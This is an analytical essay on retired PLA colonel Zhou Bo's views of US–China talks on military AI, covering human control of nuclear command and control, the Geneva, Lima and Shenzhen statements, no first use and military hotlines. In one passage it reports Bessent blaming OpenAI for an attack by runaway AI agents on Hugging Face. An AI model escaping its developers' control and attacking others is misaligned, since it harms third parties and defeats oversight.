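# Zhou Bo on official US–China dialogue about military AI risk

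## Zhou Bo and the official US–China talks on AI

Zhou Bo is a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, who writes and speaks abroad about Chinese defence policy. He thinks the Chinese and US governments both have an interest in human control, the principle that people, not AI systems, decide on the use of weapons. The principle can be read as requiring a person to approve every strike, or only as requiring that a person be able to call the machine off. Zhou does not expect the two governments to discuss AI in nuclear forces any time soon, and he thinks AI talks between the two militaries will come only in the long term, if at all. Meanwhile, he wants the armed forces to explore their existing military-to-military channels, from defence policy talks to calls between commanders.

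Almost all of this comes from one interview Zhou gave to the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published on 29 April 2024. Only two of its twenty-two questions were about AI, so there is little text to go on, and it is easy to read more into it than he said. American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva two weeks later, so his known assessment of the talks is a forecast.

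### A retired officer's standing

Zhou's publicly known posts are in military diplomacy. According to the South China Morning Post's *Zhou Bo*, a short career profile, he worked in the Foreign Affairs Office of China's Ministry of National Defense and served as a defence attaché, the officer who represents the armed forces at an embassy. He later directed the security centre of the ministry's Office for International Military Cooperation, which handles the PLA's dealings with foreign militaries. He also has first-hand experience of how little official US–China military talks can achieve. In 2013 he led a Chinese delegation to the Pentagon to discuss the law on freedom of navigation, and by his own account the two sides interpreted that law differently.

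He is now a senior fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He regularly attends the Munich Security Conference and the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence meeting in Singapore. His book *Should the World Fear China?* collects articles he wrote for *Foreign Affairs*, *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal* and other outlets. When *The Wire China* asked him the title's question in London, he said "definitely no".

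Zhou probably knows less about official thinking than foreign readers hope. On the AI dialogue, he reasons from what anyone could read in the newspapers. The two presidents had agreed to it, and the announcement left open whether the militaries would take part. He "assumes" that they might one day. Asked what to expect now that the two militaries are talking again, he mentions a new line between theatre commanders (a theatre command is one of the PLA's regional joint commands), but mostly raises questions about it, such as whether the commanders would talk regularly or only in a crisis. He says that nobody in China will disclose the size of the nuclear arsenal. He may know more than he says, but his statements sound like informed inference rather than a briefing.

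Zhou isn't a dissident either. Beijing Dialogue, a Chinese organisation, produced an authorised translation of the interview for domestic readers. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy summarised it on its website in *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP*, so the centre evidently didn't find it embarrassing. This makes Zhou a fair guide to what a loyal Chinese expert can say in public, which can go beyond the official line within limits.

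Zhou does offer some ideas of his own within that range. In the 2024 interview he suggested that NATO might promise, without asking anything in return, not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against Russia. China has had such a pledge, known as no first use, as its policy for decades. Zhou told The Wire China he hoped his own government would keep the pledge, avoid seeking spheres of influence and be extremely careful about using force. Government documents are better evidence of Beijing's line than Zhou's repetition of it, and he speaks for himself when he goes beyond it. His remarks on AI are useful as the reasoning of someone with experience of such talks, rather than as inside information.

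### From San Francisco to Geneva

The official US–China talks on AI go back to a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would discuss AI. Zhou pointed out in his interview the following April that the announcement did not specify whether the armed forces would take part.

The delegations, both led by civilians, met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

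Afterwards each side published its own account. The White House described a candid and constructive exchange and stressed that AI systems should be safe, secure and trustworthy. It added that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by" China. The Chinese foreign ministry stressed the role of the United Nations in governing AI and objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second meeting.

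Two of Zhou's colleagues at the Tsinghua centre did comment on the meeting two weeks later. In *Keeping the genie bottled*, Sun and Zhang (2024) called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive" and described it as the way to carry out what the presidents had agreed. They said the United States prizes AI for military and cybersecurity uses, while China cares more about economic development and is cautious about military uses. This account flatters China and is best read as advocacy. The PLA has its own interest in the technology, and Zhou himself said it must keep pace with drones and "maybe artificial intelligence one day".

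Sun and Zhang's practical advice has held up better. They saw that the American presidential election of November 2024 could interrupt the talks, and urged both governments to set up regular meetings that would continue after it. They proposed starting with small-scale cooperation on shared concerns, and suggested that the two countries could add AI to their existing dialogues.

The regular meetings did not take place. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their officials held no second session on AI before Biden left office in January 2025. Donald Trump's administration did not hold one in its first year either. Two years passed between the Geneva session and the next agreement to talk.

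### The talks resume in 2026

That agreement came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Guo spoke of both promoting and governing AI, but gave no date or agenda. Nearly two months later, Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the public still knew little more.

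The change since 2024 was partly technological. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented capacity for cyberattacks, and Chow connects it with growing worry about AI risk at high levels in both capitals. Chow also collected the views of former American officials who favoured talking even for its own sake. Jeannette Chu, a former senior export control attaché at the embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its failures and vulnerabilities. This argument makes sense for the American public, but it would hardly reassure a Chinese officer.

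By July, Quartz (2026) had reported, citing a Reuters story based on five anonymous sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation at talks in September, before Xi's visit to the United States. These would be the first official AI talks under Trump.

A new official session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September 2026, at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. Bessent led for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also attended. The session was a round of trade talks with AI on the agenda, and the two sides gave AI different emphasis. Bessent told reporters that the talks had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The official Chinese account, available in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold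 dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the very end.

China's commerce ministry then described the session as the "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Without that qualifier the phrase is misleading, because the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. In Geneva, a Chinese foreign ministry department head met White House and State Department staff. In 2026, a vice-premier met a US cabinet secretary, which raised the rank of the talks but moved them to officials who mainly deal with tariffs. Sun and Zhang had suggested more or less this when they wrote of using existing dialogues, though they may not have had the trade talks in mind.

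Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent told CNBC the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, and that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He hoped they would reach a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including in cyberspace. In the same interview, he blamed OpenAI's management for an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier can discuss all of these dangers without mentioning weapons, which were the subject of Zhou's two AI questions.

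Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. It produced an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the same two items but calls the subject "Super Intelligence", or SI, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". It is unclear whether the change of name also changes the scope. A dialogue on superintelligence could leave out the drones and targeting software that armies use today, which a dialogue on AI could include.

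Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI work. Lonergan therefore treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary practices, such as notifying the other side of an incident, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. By that modest standard, a hotline could be quite valuable if the other side answers it.

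It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate session. Bessent previewed it before leaving for China, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions plans to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But this was an agreement between leaders, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the officials' dialogue as due that month. No report that the officials met separately seems to have appeared by early December, so the New York session is the latest official one that is certain.

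### Track II dialogue

Unofficial talks also take place alongside the official ones. Diplomats use the term Track II dialogue for meetings among scholars, former officials and retired officers, whose words don't bind any government. The format is meant to let participants suggest an idea, watch the reaction and tell people at home about it. If a serving official did the same, the other side might treat the idea as an offer.

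The obvious example on AI is a series of talks on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Zhou's own centre at Tsinghua have run since 2019. Its participants were discussing military questions years before the two governments met in Geneva. Their agreements don't bind either government, and a report that "the US and China discussed" some military use of AI may well refer to unofficial talks like these.

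Neither the South China Morning Post nor Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy mentions the series when introducing Zhou. He may still take part, since he is a retired officer who works at the host institution and talks about these matters, but those facts do not show that he does. The nearest thing to evidence is a story he told The Wire China about a two-day meeting between American and Chinese experts at which, as he remembers it, each side kept asking the other what it wanted. He named neither the organiser nor the subject, which could have been AI, Taiwan or the relationship in general.

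## What Zhou Bo thinks the two governments can agree on

Zhou argued for official talks on military AI in about two sentences of the April 2024 interview. The newspaper had asked how China was applying AI in its armed forces and whether it could cooperate with the United States in this area. The San Francisco announcement hadn't mentioned the militaries, but Zhou thought including them was "not entirely impossible in the long term". He reasoned that both countries understand why people must control weapons systems, and added that advanced AI had made the issue "more acute".

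Zhou's argument doesn't explain why a shared belief in human control would give the two governments something to negotiate, since either can keep people in charge of its own weapons without the other's agreement. They would have a reason to negotiate if each worried that the other might give up human control. A weapon that waits for a person to approve each shot is slower than one that doesn't, so a commander who suspects the enemy of dropping that approval will be tempted to drop it too. Talks could then help each side reassure the other. Zhou may have had something like this in mind when he said that better AI makes the problem more acute, but he didn't explain the connection.

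He also seems to have overestimated how much time there was. In the same answer he said he didn't think anyone had yet seen AI applied "directly in military warfare", and that even the United States hadn't demonstrated it. Two months earlier, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, had told Bloomberg that machine-learning software helped pick out targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In 2026, American newspapers reported that the US military had used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and then in the air campaign against Iran.

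Zhou's remark is easier to defend if "directly" refers only to machines that choose targets and fire by themselves. In all of these cases, as far as the reports show, the software helped people find or assess targets, and people ordered the attacks. But a narrow definition of use also means that human control has to cover less, and much of the practical risk lies in software that advises a hurried officer.

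### Do nuclear talks need equal arsenals?

The interviewer also asked whether the two countries could give priority to preventing some dangerous uses of AI, for example in nuclear weapons. Zhou thought this would be hard to discuss in the near future because the area is so sensitive. He said the two governments held no official consultations or negotiations on nuclear matters, and that this would change only if China drastically expanded its arsenal or the United States massively cut its own, both of which he considered impossible.

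Then he said that both countries should make an effort anyway. He said advanced AI should stay out of the most crucial military areas, including nuclear weapons. Nothing was more important, in his view, than "absolute human control of the nuclear command and control system", though he thinks this is the goal the governments are least ready to discuss. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a state orders, releases or withholds its nuclear weapons.

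The claim about consultations is wrong if taken literally. Officials from the two countries met in Washington on 6 November 2023 to discuss arms control and non-proliferation, and the Chinese foreign ministry described the meeting as consultations. Zhou may have meant that nothing regular or substantial was under way, which would be fair. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The difference in arsenals hadn't prevented the meeting and wasn't China's stated reason for suspending the talks.

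The American nuclear arsenal is much larger than China's. In *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction*, published that August, Zhou (2024) cited a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that China had 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 410 a year before. The institute put the American military stockpile at about 3,700. Zhou also cited a US Defense Department projection that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035. This threefold increase is hard to reconcile with his statement in April that a drastic increase was impossible, though it would still leave China with far fewer warheads than the United States has now.

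Whether this gap rules out an agreement depends on what the agreement requires of each side. A declaration of principle, such as a joint statement that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, does not reduce either side's arsenal, so a state with 500 warheads can make one with a state that has 3,700 and lose nothing.

A negotiated limit on warheads is different, because a freeze at present levels would require China to accept permanent inferiority, while an equal ceiling would require the United States to make nearly all the cuts. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic forces, could set the same ceiling for both countries because their arsenals were about the same size. Zhou's premise makes good sense here, and it resembles Beijing's long-standing position that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce first.

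The difference in arsenal size matters less for a limit on AI, because a rule that no software may launch a missile would restrict both countries equally, however many missiles they had. But it does matter when one side wants to check that the other is obeying. A small nuclear force survives partly because the enemy doesn't know where everything is or how orders reach it, and an inspector who examined the command software might learn some of this. China would therefore probably have more to fear from inspection than the United States would. Software is also harder to verify than missile silos, which inspectors can count, because an operator could change a program after they left.

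Zhou's own essay describes an agreement that China and the United States reached despite their unequal arsenals. In June 1998, when the American nuclear arsenal was many times larger than the Chinese one, they jointly declared that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. Zhou calls this "largely a symbolic and unverifiable step" but still thinks it was worth taking, partly because it led to a similar statement by five nuclear powers in May 2000. If the two governments could reach a symbolic agreement then, unequal arsenals can't explain why they should be unable to reach one about AI.

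### Seoul, Lima and Shenzhen

In September 2024 about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document. One passage called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. China's refusal applied to the whole document, which covered much besides nuclear weapons, so it does not show that Beijing rejected this principle. China had also backed a more general call to action at the previous summit, in The Hague in 2023. The blueprint was not binding and did not define control or involvement.

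Two months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear point by themselves. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account included the same commitment. They also spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not specify which practices would be imprudent.

The leaders agreed on the Lima wording less than seven months after Zhou had called such a discussion difficult in the near future. China still had fewer warheads than the United States, and the arms control talks were still suspended. Zhou was too pessimistic about whether the leaders could say anything together about AI and nuclear weapons. His doubt holds up better if he meant detailed talks between officials. The Lima wording leaves open what counts as "the decision", whether control includes the warnings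 and advice that come before it, and how either country would know that the other was keeping its word.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is less clear, because the two governments describe it differently. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying both presidents accepted that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the same interview he described it more narrowly, as a rule that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

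One version covers any military decision, while the others cover only major actions, and Bessent did not explain what makes an action major. A single drone strike or the jamming of a radar might not qualify, though either could start a larger fight. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who glances at a screen and presses a button is involved in the attack, even without time to understand the software's recommendation. Read literally, Bessent's longer sentence even describes the machine making the decision with a person present.

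The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is broader and vaguer. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence doesn't mention weapons or armed forces, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's proposal, with no reply from Trump. Xi had already used the words "under human control" at the White House two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), while Trump was resisting curbs on the technology. Xi may well have agreed in Shenzhen to what Bessent described, but the Chinese text does not confirm it.

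There seems to be no written American account of the point. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding probably didn't come from detailed preparation by officials. Bessent previewed the Shenzhen talks at a dinner in New York on 11 November, and 凤凰网's account, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), mentions the planned alert channel and model testing but not military decisions.

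The American version of Shenzhen goes further than Lima because it covers military action in general, not only nuclear weapons, which is closer to the "weapons systems" of Zhou's first answer. But neither government's account repeats Lima's specific commitment on nuclear use, and it is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by what Biden agreed.

On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This is the most direct evidence against Zhou's premise, since China agreed to official nuclear talks with two countries that have much larger arsenals without waiting for them to disarm. But the three leaders promised only talks. The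 declaration includes no ceiling on weapons, no inspections and no date, and it doesn't mention AI. If the three governments later discuss weapons numbers, Zhou's objection could again apply in full.

### When AI produces the warning

Suppose a country's satellites pick up what may be a missile attack. An AI system combines the satellite data with radar readings and wrongly reports, with high confidence, that missiles are on their way. Officers pass the report up the chain of command to the national leader, who has perhaps ten minutes to decide. The leader believes the report and orders a launch.

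The Lima principle seems to be satisfied because a person made the decision, and Bessent's version of Shenzhen is satisfied because a person was involved. The Seoul wording is the most demanding of the three. A warning *informs* the decision, so people would have to control that stage as well. It is still unclear what this requires in practice. Perhaps an officer would have to examine the raw data, or a second system built on different principles would have to confirm the warning.

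A Soviet false alarm in 1983 shows why the warning stage matters. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that a real attack would not begin with so few and reported a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a rule that only protected the leader's final decision would not have required a human in his position. His reason for doubting the warning was also simple enough for a layman to understand. An officer might find it much harder to overrule a system that has been right a thousand times and can't provide an explanation in the minutes available.

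The most natural reading of Zhou's phrase "absolute human control" is that he would keep the AI out of the warning centre. That is stricter than anything the two governments have agreed. He applied the phrase to the whole command and control system, which normally includes early warning, and he had just said that advanced AI should not be applied to nuclear weapons at all. But he was answering a reporter's question in a few sentences and did not define the phrase, so he may have meant only that a human must give the order.

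Zhou's colleague Sun Chenghao considers a full ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The two men perhaps disagree less than it seems. Zhou spoke of "this kind of advanced AI", which could leave room for older and more predictable programs, and Sun's position doesn't rule out banning particular uses, such as letting software authorise a launch. But Sun's approach would be harder to negotiate, because officials would have to agree function by function where AI is acceptable. They would then have to discuss how their warning and command systems work, which is the sort of conversation Zhou expected them to avoid. A total ban is simpler to write down, but neither country could easily check it, and a government that thought AI made its warnings more reliable would have a reason to cheat.

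### No first use

In an August 2024 essay, published in *Foreign Policy* and on the website of the National University of Singapore's Asia Research Institute, Zhou argues that nuclear powers could promise not to use nuclear weapons first, except in retaliation for an attack with any weapon of mass destruction. He thinks that no nuclear-armed state will join a ban on nuclear weapons soon, and that persuading these states to reduce their stockpiles is very hard while they compete so intensely. He therefore proposes controlling the policies on using nuclear weapons and leaving the number of weapons alone.

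Zhou thinks Asia is the easier place to begin. China and Russia have already promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and he suggests that China and the United States could do the same. He thinks this would make a collision at sea or in the air, or a conflict involving an American ally such as Japan or the Philippines, less likely to escalate. Under his more ambitious plan for Europe, NATO would stop expanding in return for a Russian pledge.

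This fits poorly with his April interview, in which he said official nuclear talks would have to wait for a huge change in one arsenal or the other. In the essay, he thinks the two countries can make a nuclear agreement with their arsenals as they are. The simplest explanation is that he meant talks about reductions in the interview and a promise about behaviour in the essay. If so, a pledge on human control is the same kind of promise as no first use, and he gave the wrong reason for doubting near-term progress on AI.

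Washington has serious objections to no first use. Allies such as Japan and South Korea rely on the possibility that the United States would use nuclear weapons to stop an overwhelming conventional attack, and a pledge would remove that possibility. Zhou replies that the Biden administration already reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances", so American policy was closer to China's than it looked. But the obvious example of such circumstances is a conventional attack about to overrun an ally, and the pledge would rule out a nuclear response to it.

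American scholars also doubt that China would keep its promise if it were losing a war over Taiwan. Zhou answers that a stronger China would find the promise easier to keep. He reports that at semi-official talks in Shanghai in March 2024, the Chinese delegates said they were absolutely convinced that China could win such a war without nuclear weapons. This may reassure Americans who fear nuclear escalation, but it is unlikely to reassure people in Taiwan. A government's confidence before a war is also poor evidence of what it would do if the war went badly.

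The essay doesn't discuss AI, but the false warning described above is a problem for its central idea. A leader who believes that enemy missiles are in the air can order a launch and sincerely call it retaliation. If the warning was false, a country that had promised never to strike first would have done so by mistake. Waiting until a warhead has exploded removes this danger, but it means losing some of one's own weapons. Zhou notes that China may now keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime, which makes a quick launch more feasible. No first use and human control over warnings therefore support each other, and a government serious about the first would have good reason to want the second.

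### Who should write the rules

By the middle of 2026 Zhou was asking for more than eventual talks. At a lecture at Tsinghua University by Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Zhou said that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe to act, according to Yang in *‘Machine warfare is coming’*. Geiss thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the present climate, but said countries broadly agreed that people must keep control over the use of force and that AI should be kept strictly out of nuclear command and control.

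This is close to what Zhou had said two years before, so his position on nuclear weapons is hardly eccentric. Geiss also proposed a more specific measure, a moratorium on crossing certain critical technical thresholds that scientists would define, and hoped Washington and Beijing would take it up. In his reported remark, Zhou doesn't specify what the rules should contain.

Zhou's proposal has practical appeal, since rules that the two leading powers ignored would be worth little. It also departs somewhat from Beijing's usual emphasis on the United Nations, where smaller countries have a say. Those countries might reasonably ask why the two governments with the most to gain from military AI should be the ones to regulate it. China and the United States would also first have to agree on what human control means, which they avoided doing in their statements in Lima and Shenzhen.

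## Mistrust and the role of military-to-military channels

Since the 1990s, American and Chinese officers have argued over how close their ships and aircraft may come to each other. Zhou (2021), in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, called the argument a Catch-22. The Americans ask for technical rules on close encounters, and the Chinese answer that the encounters take place in Chinese waters and should stop. If the Americans ask Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the Chinese reply, "You are safest when you stay away."

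Most of these encounters happen in China's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, far beyond its 12-mile territorial sea. The United States holds that any country's armed forces may sail, fly and gather intelligence there, while China considers American surveillance there a provocation. A rule about safe distances implies that the Americans may be in the zone, so a Chinese officer could easily see signing one as a concession. Zhou doesn't say this outright, but it would explain why a request that sounds modest in Washington has met so much resistance.

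In the 2024 interview, Zhou also pointed out that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". He said the Americans talk about safety, meaning that ships and crews come to no harm, while the Chinese talk about security, which includes sovereignty, rights and interests.

The ambiguity of *anquan* probably causes less trouble than this suggests. In *Trust but Talk* (2025), a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo, Zhou says that the best legal experts on both sides attended the talks he led at the Pentagon in 2013. They agreed only that countries should practise freedom of navigation as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea stipulates. They disagreed about what that freedom includes, which purposes count as peaceful and how much regard a foreign navy owes the coastal state. People who can argue at that level know which meaning of *anquan* the other side has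 in mind, so a better translation would not have resolved their disagreement.

The ambiguity could still matter for AI, although Zhou doesn't make the connection. The usual Chinese term for AI safety can also mean AI security, and Lonergan notes that China sees AI partly as a risk to the regime and the Communist Party. An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of a model that escapes its developers' control, while a Chinese official could accept expecting to discuss many more risks, including political ones.

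Zhou cites the Pentagon's count of more than 180 Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, or about one every four days. The Pentagon counted only intercepts it considered "coercive and risky", so the total was presumably higher. Zhou thinks another collision like the one in 2001, which killed a Chinese pilot, is at least in theory only a matter of time. He defends the intercepts by saying that the Americans come too close to China. That explains why the PLA intercepts them but not why its pilots fly dangerously, which is what the Americans complain about.

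### Borrowing from the Cold War

Zhou's remedy is what he calls professionalism. In the 2021 article, he wanted the two armed forces to begin by observing the agreements they already had. Crews need training as well as rules, because a safe distance depends on visibility, how quickly a ship can turn and what its captain thinks the other ship will do. The two militaries had held joint drills for such encounters in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and Zhou wanted them to continue. He also welcomed the first meeting of a crisis communications working group in October 2020, because defence officials there discussed, for the first time by his account, what to do after an incident.

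He proposed similar confidence-building measures for newer fields. He thought both sides should refrain from cyberattacks on critical networks such as military command systems, and might eventually exchange lists of targets that neither would attack. He cited as a precedent the 2013 arrangements between the United States and Russia, which linked their computer emergency teams and provided for warnings of cyber exercises. Such lists would be awkward to write, though, because they would reveal where the other side could do the most damage.

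He wrote that if the two countries couldn't prevent the use of AI in weapons, they could lead in building international norms and reducing the risks from military systems that use it. He wanted this done soon, and cited John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of the Brookings Institution, who argued that armed forces will be reluctant to give up AI once they have paid to build it into their systems. The American campaigns of 2026 have made this argument more convincing than it was in 2021.

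Zhou recognises that the Cold War comparison is imperfect. Washington and Moscow had clearly defined spheres of influence, which helped them avoid direct confrontation, while American and Chinese forces don't even have a buffer zone between them. He adds that mutually assured destruction, each side's ability to destroy the other even after being attacked, restrained the superpowers. He sees no such balance between Washington and Beijing.

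Zhou makes the comparison harder than necessary by counting the major nuclear treaties, such as the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, as confidence-building measures. Those treaties limited weapons and worked between two countries with similar arsenals. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a better precedent. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other on the high seas, where neither country had a sphere of influence. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and naval officers met every year to review complaints.

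In 2023 Zhou proposed that China and the United States adopt a mechanism like one that Washington and Moscow had agreed. In December 2022 a Chinese J-11 fighter had flown within metres of an American RC-135 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. Zhou considered that sea more dangerous than the Taiwan Strait, where he thought each side understood the other's bottom line. Chan reported in *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?* that a former US Defense Department official who had managed relations with the Chinese military was sceptical and thought the level of tension undermined the historical comparison.

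Tension alone doesn't seem a strong objection. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. A more serious difference is that both superpowers had global navies, so both stood to gain from freedom of navigation. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in February 1988, and by September 1989 the two governments had signed a shared interpretation of the rules on passage through territorial waters. Zhou's delegation to the Pentagon found no comparable agreement to sign.

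The procedural part of the analogy holds best. Hotlines, rules for encounters between ships, and regular meetings about complaints require only that both sides want to avoid an accident, and Zhou says they do. The arms treaties don't carry over, and neither does the shared reading of maritime law, at least for now. China may become more interested in the American reading as its navy operates further from home.

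China and the United States also already have much of the procedural part. They agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on military safety at sea, and in 2014 they adopted rules of behaviour for encounters. Keeping these agreements, as Zhou advised in 2021, would do more than adding a new one.

Like Zhou, the Chinese officer Ge wants Beijing to pursue confidence-building measures modeled on those between the United States and the Soviet Union. But Ge says in *A Review of U.S.-USSR Confidence-Building Measures During the Cold War* that concessions should be roughly equivalent and that the two sides should build trust in other areas first. Zhou's *Trust but Talk* follows neither recommendation. None of its sixteen proposals applies only to China, but three apply only to the United States: reducing or ending naval patrols, avoiding steps that would make Beijing give up on peaceful unification with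 Taiwan, and giving a credible assurance about the "One China" policy.

Zhou is more persuasive about trust. His title plays on Ronald Reagan's "trust but verify", which he reads as a polite way of admitting that there was no trust. The United States and the Soviet Union still cooperated, so he thinks Beijing and Washington can start talking before they trust each other.

### The break in military contact

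In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing responded by cancelling the defence policy talks, the maritime safety meetings and a planned conversation between theatre commanders. Regular contact resumed only after the San Francisco summit in November 2023. The break therefore covered more than half of the two years in which the Pentagon counted the 180 intercepts.

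If one side cuts off contact to show its anger, the channel is likely to be closed just when an accident would be hardest to contain, which is a serious problem for Zhou's remedy. Zhou warns that a mistake over Taiwan could halt all dealings with Beijing. He means this as advice to Washington, but it also gives Washington reason to doubt that China would answer a hotline.

Contact recovered slowly. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke with his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, in April 2024 (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*), two weeks before Zhou's interview appeared. That November, Dong declined to meet Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first breakdown in a year. Biden and Xi had made their statement in Lima about human control of nuclear weapons only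 days earlier, so the leaders could evidently agree on a statement about AI while their defence ministers weren't meeting.

By late 2026 the mood was much better. In 2025 Zhou had described a speech by Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, at the Shangri-La Dialogue as an "all-out attack". Hegseth's speech there a year later contained fewer attacks on China and did not mention Taiwan, according to Zhou's *Does Pete Hegseth's volte-face on China reflect an America in decline?* (2026).

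The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) names the lead officials as Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA office where Zhou once worked. They discussed additional crisis management channels and ways to communicate quickly, but neither side's account mentions AI.

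China's defence ministry called this the group's fourth meeting, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). Zhou wrote in July 2025 that the group had lapsed after its first meeting because of Covid and later tensions. If the American account is right that the group meets every year, he had probably overlooked at least one meeting, which is another reason not to treat him as an insider.

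The maritime safety talks also continued, with officers meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how the two sides had applied the rules for air and sea encounters over the year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

### The line between theatre commanders

Zhou is most interested in the new channel between regional commanders, which the two presidents agreed on in November 2023. That month he told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that direct talks at this level would be the most efficient. National leaders make the big decisions in a crisis, but aircrews and sailors have to deal with it first, so he wanted the talks to be between people as close to those crews as possible. This assumes that a Chinese theatre commander could say something useful without first asking Beijing, which is far from certain.

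By April 2024 he was wondering which Chinese commands would use the line. The United States has a single command for the whole region, but its reconnaissance flights pass through the areas of China's Southern, Eastern and Northern theatre commands. He also asked whether the commanders would talk regularly or only in a crisis, and what they would do about a dangerous situation involving a third party.

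At least two of the three Chinese commands have had contact with the American commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo. He held a video call with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theatre Command in 2024. Around the beginning of September 2026, he met General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for the Taiwan Strait, at a conference of defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *中美两大战区司令首度会晤* (2026), described this as their first bilateral meeting. China's defence ministry confirmed that Yang's delegation had met the American side, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中方在亞太國防軍司令會議倡加強地區防務合作* (2026). There seems to be no public sign of similar contact with the Northern Theatre Command.

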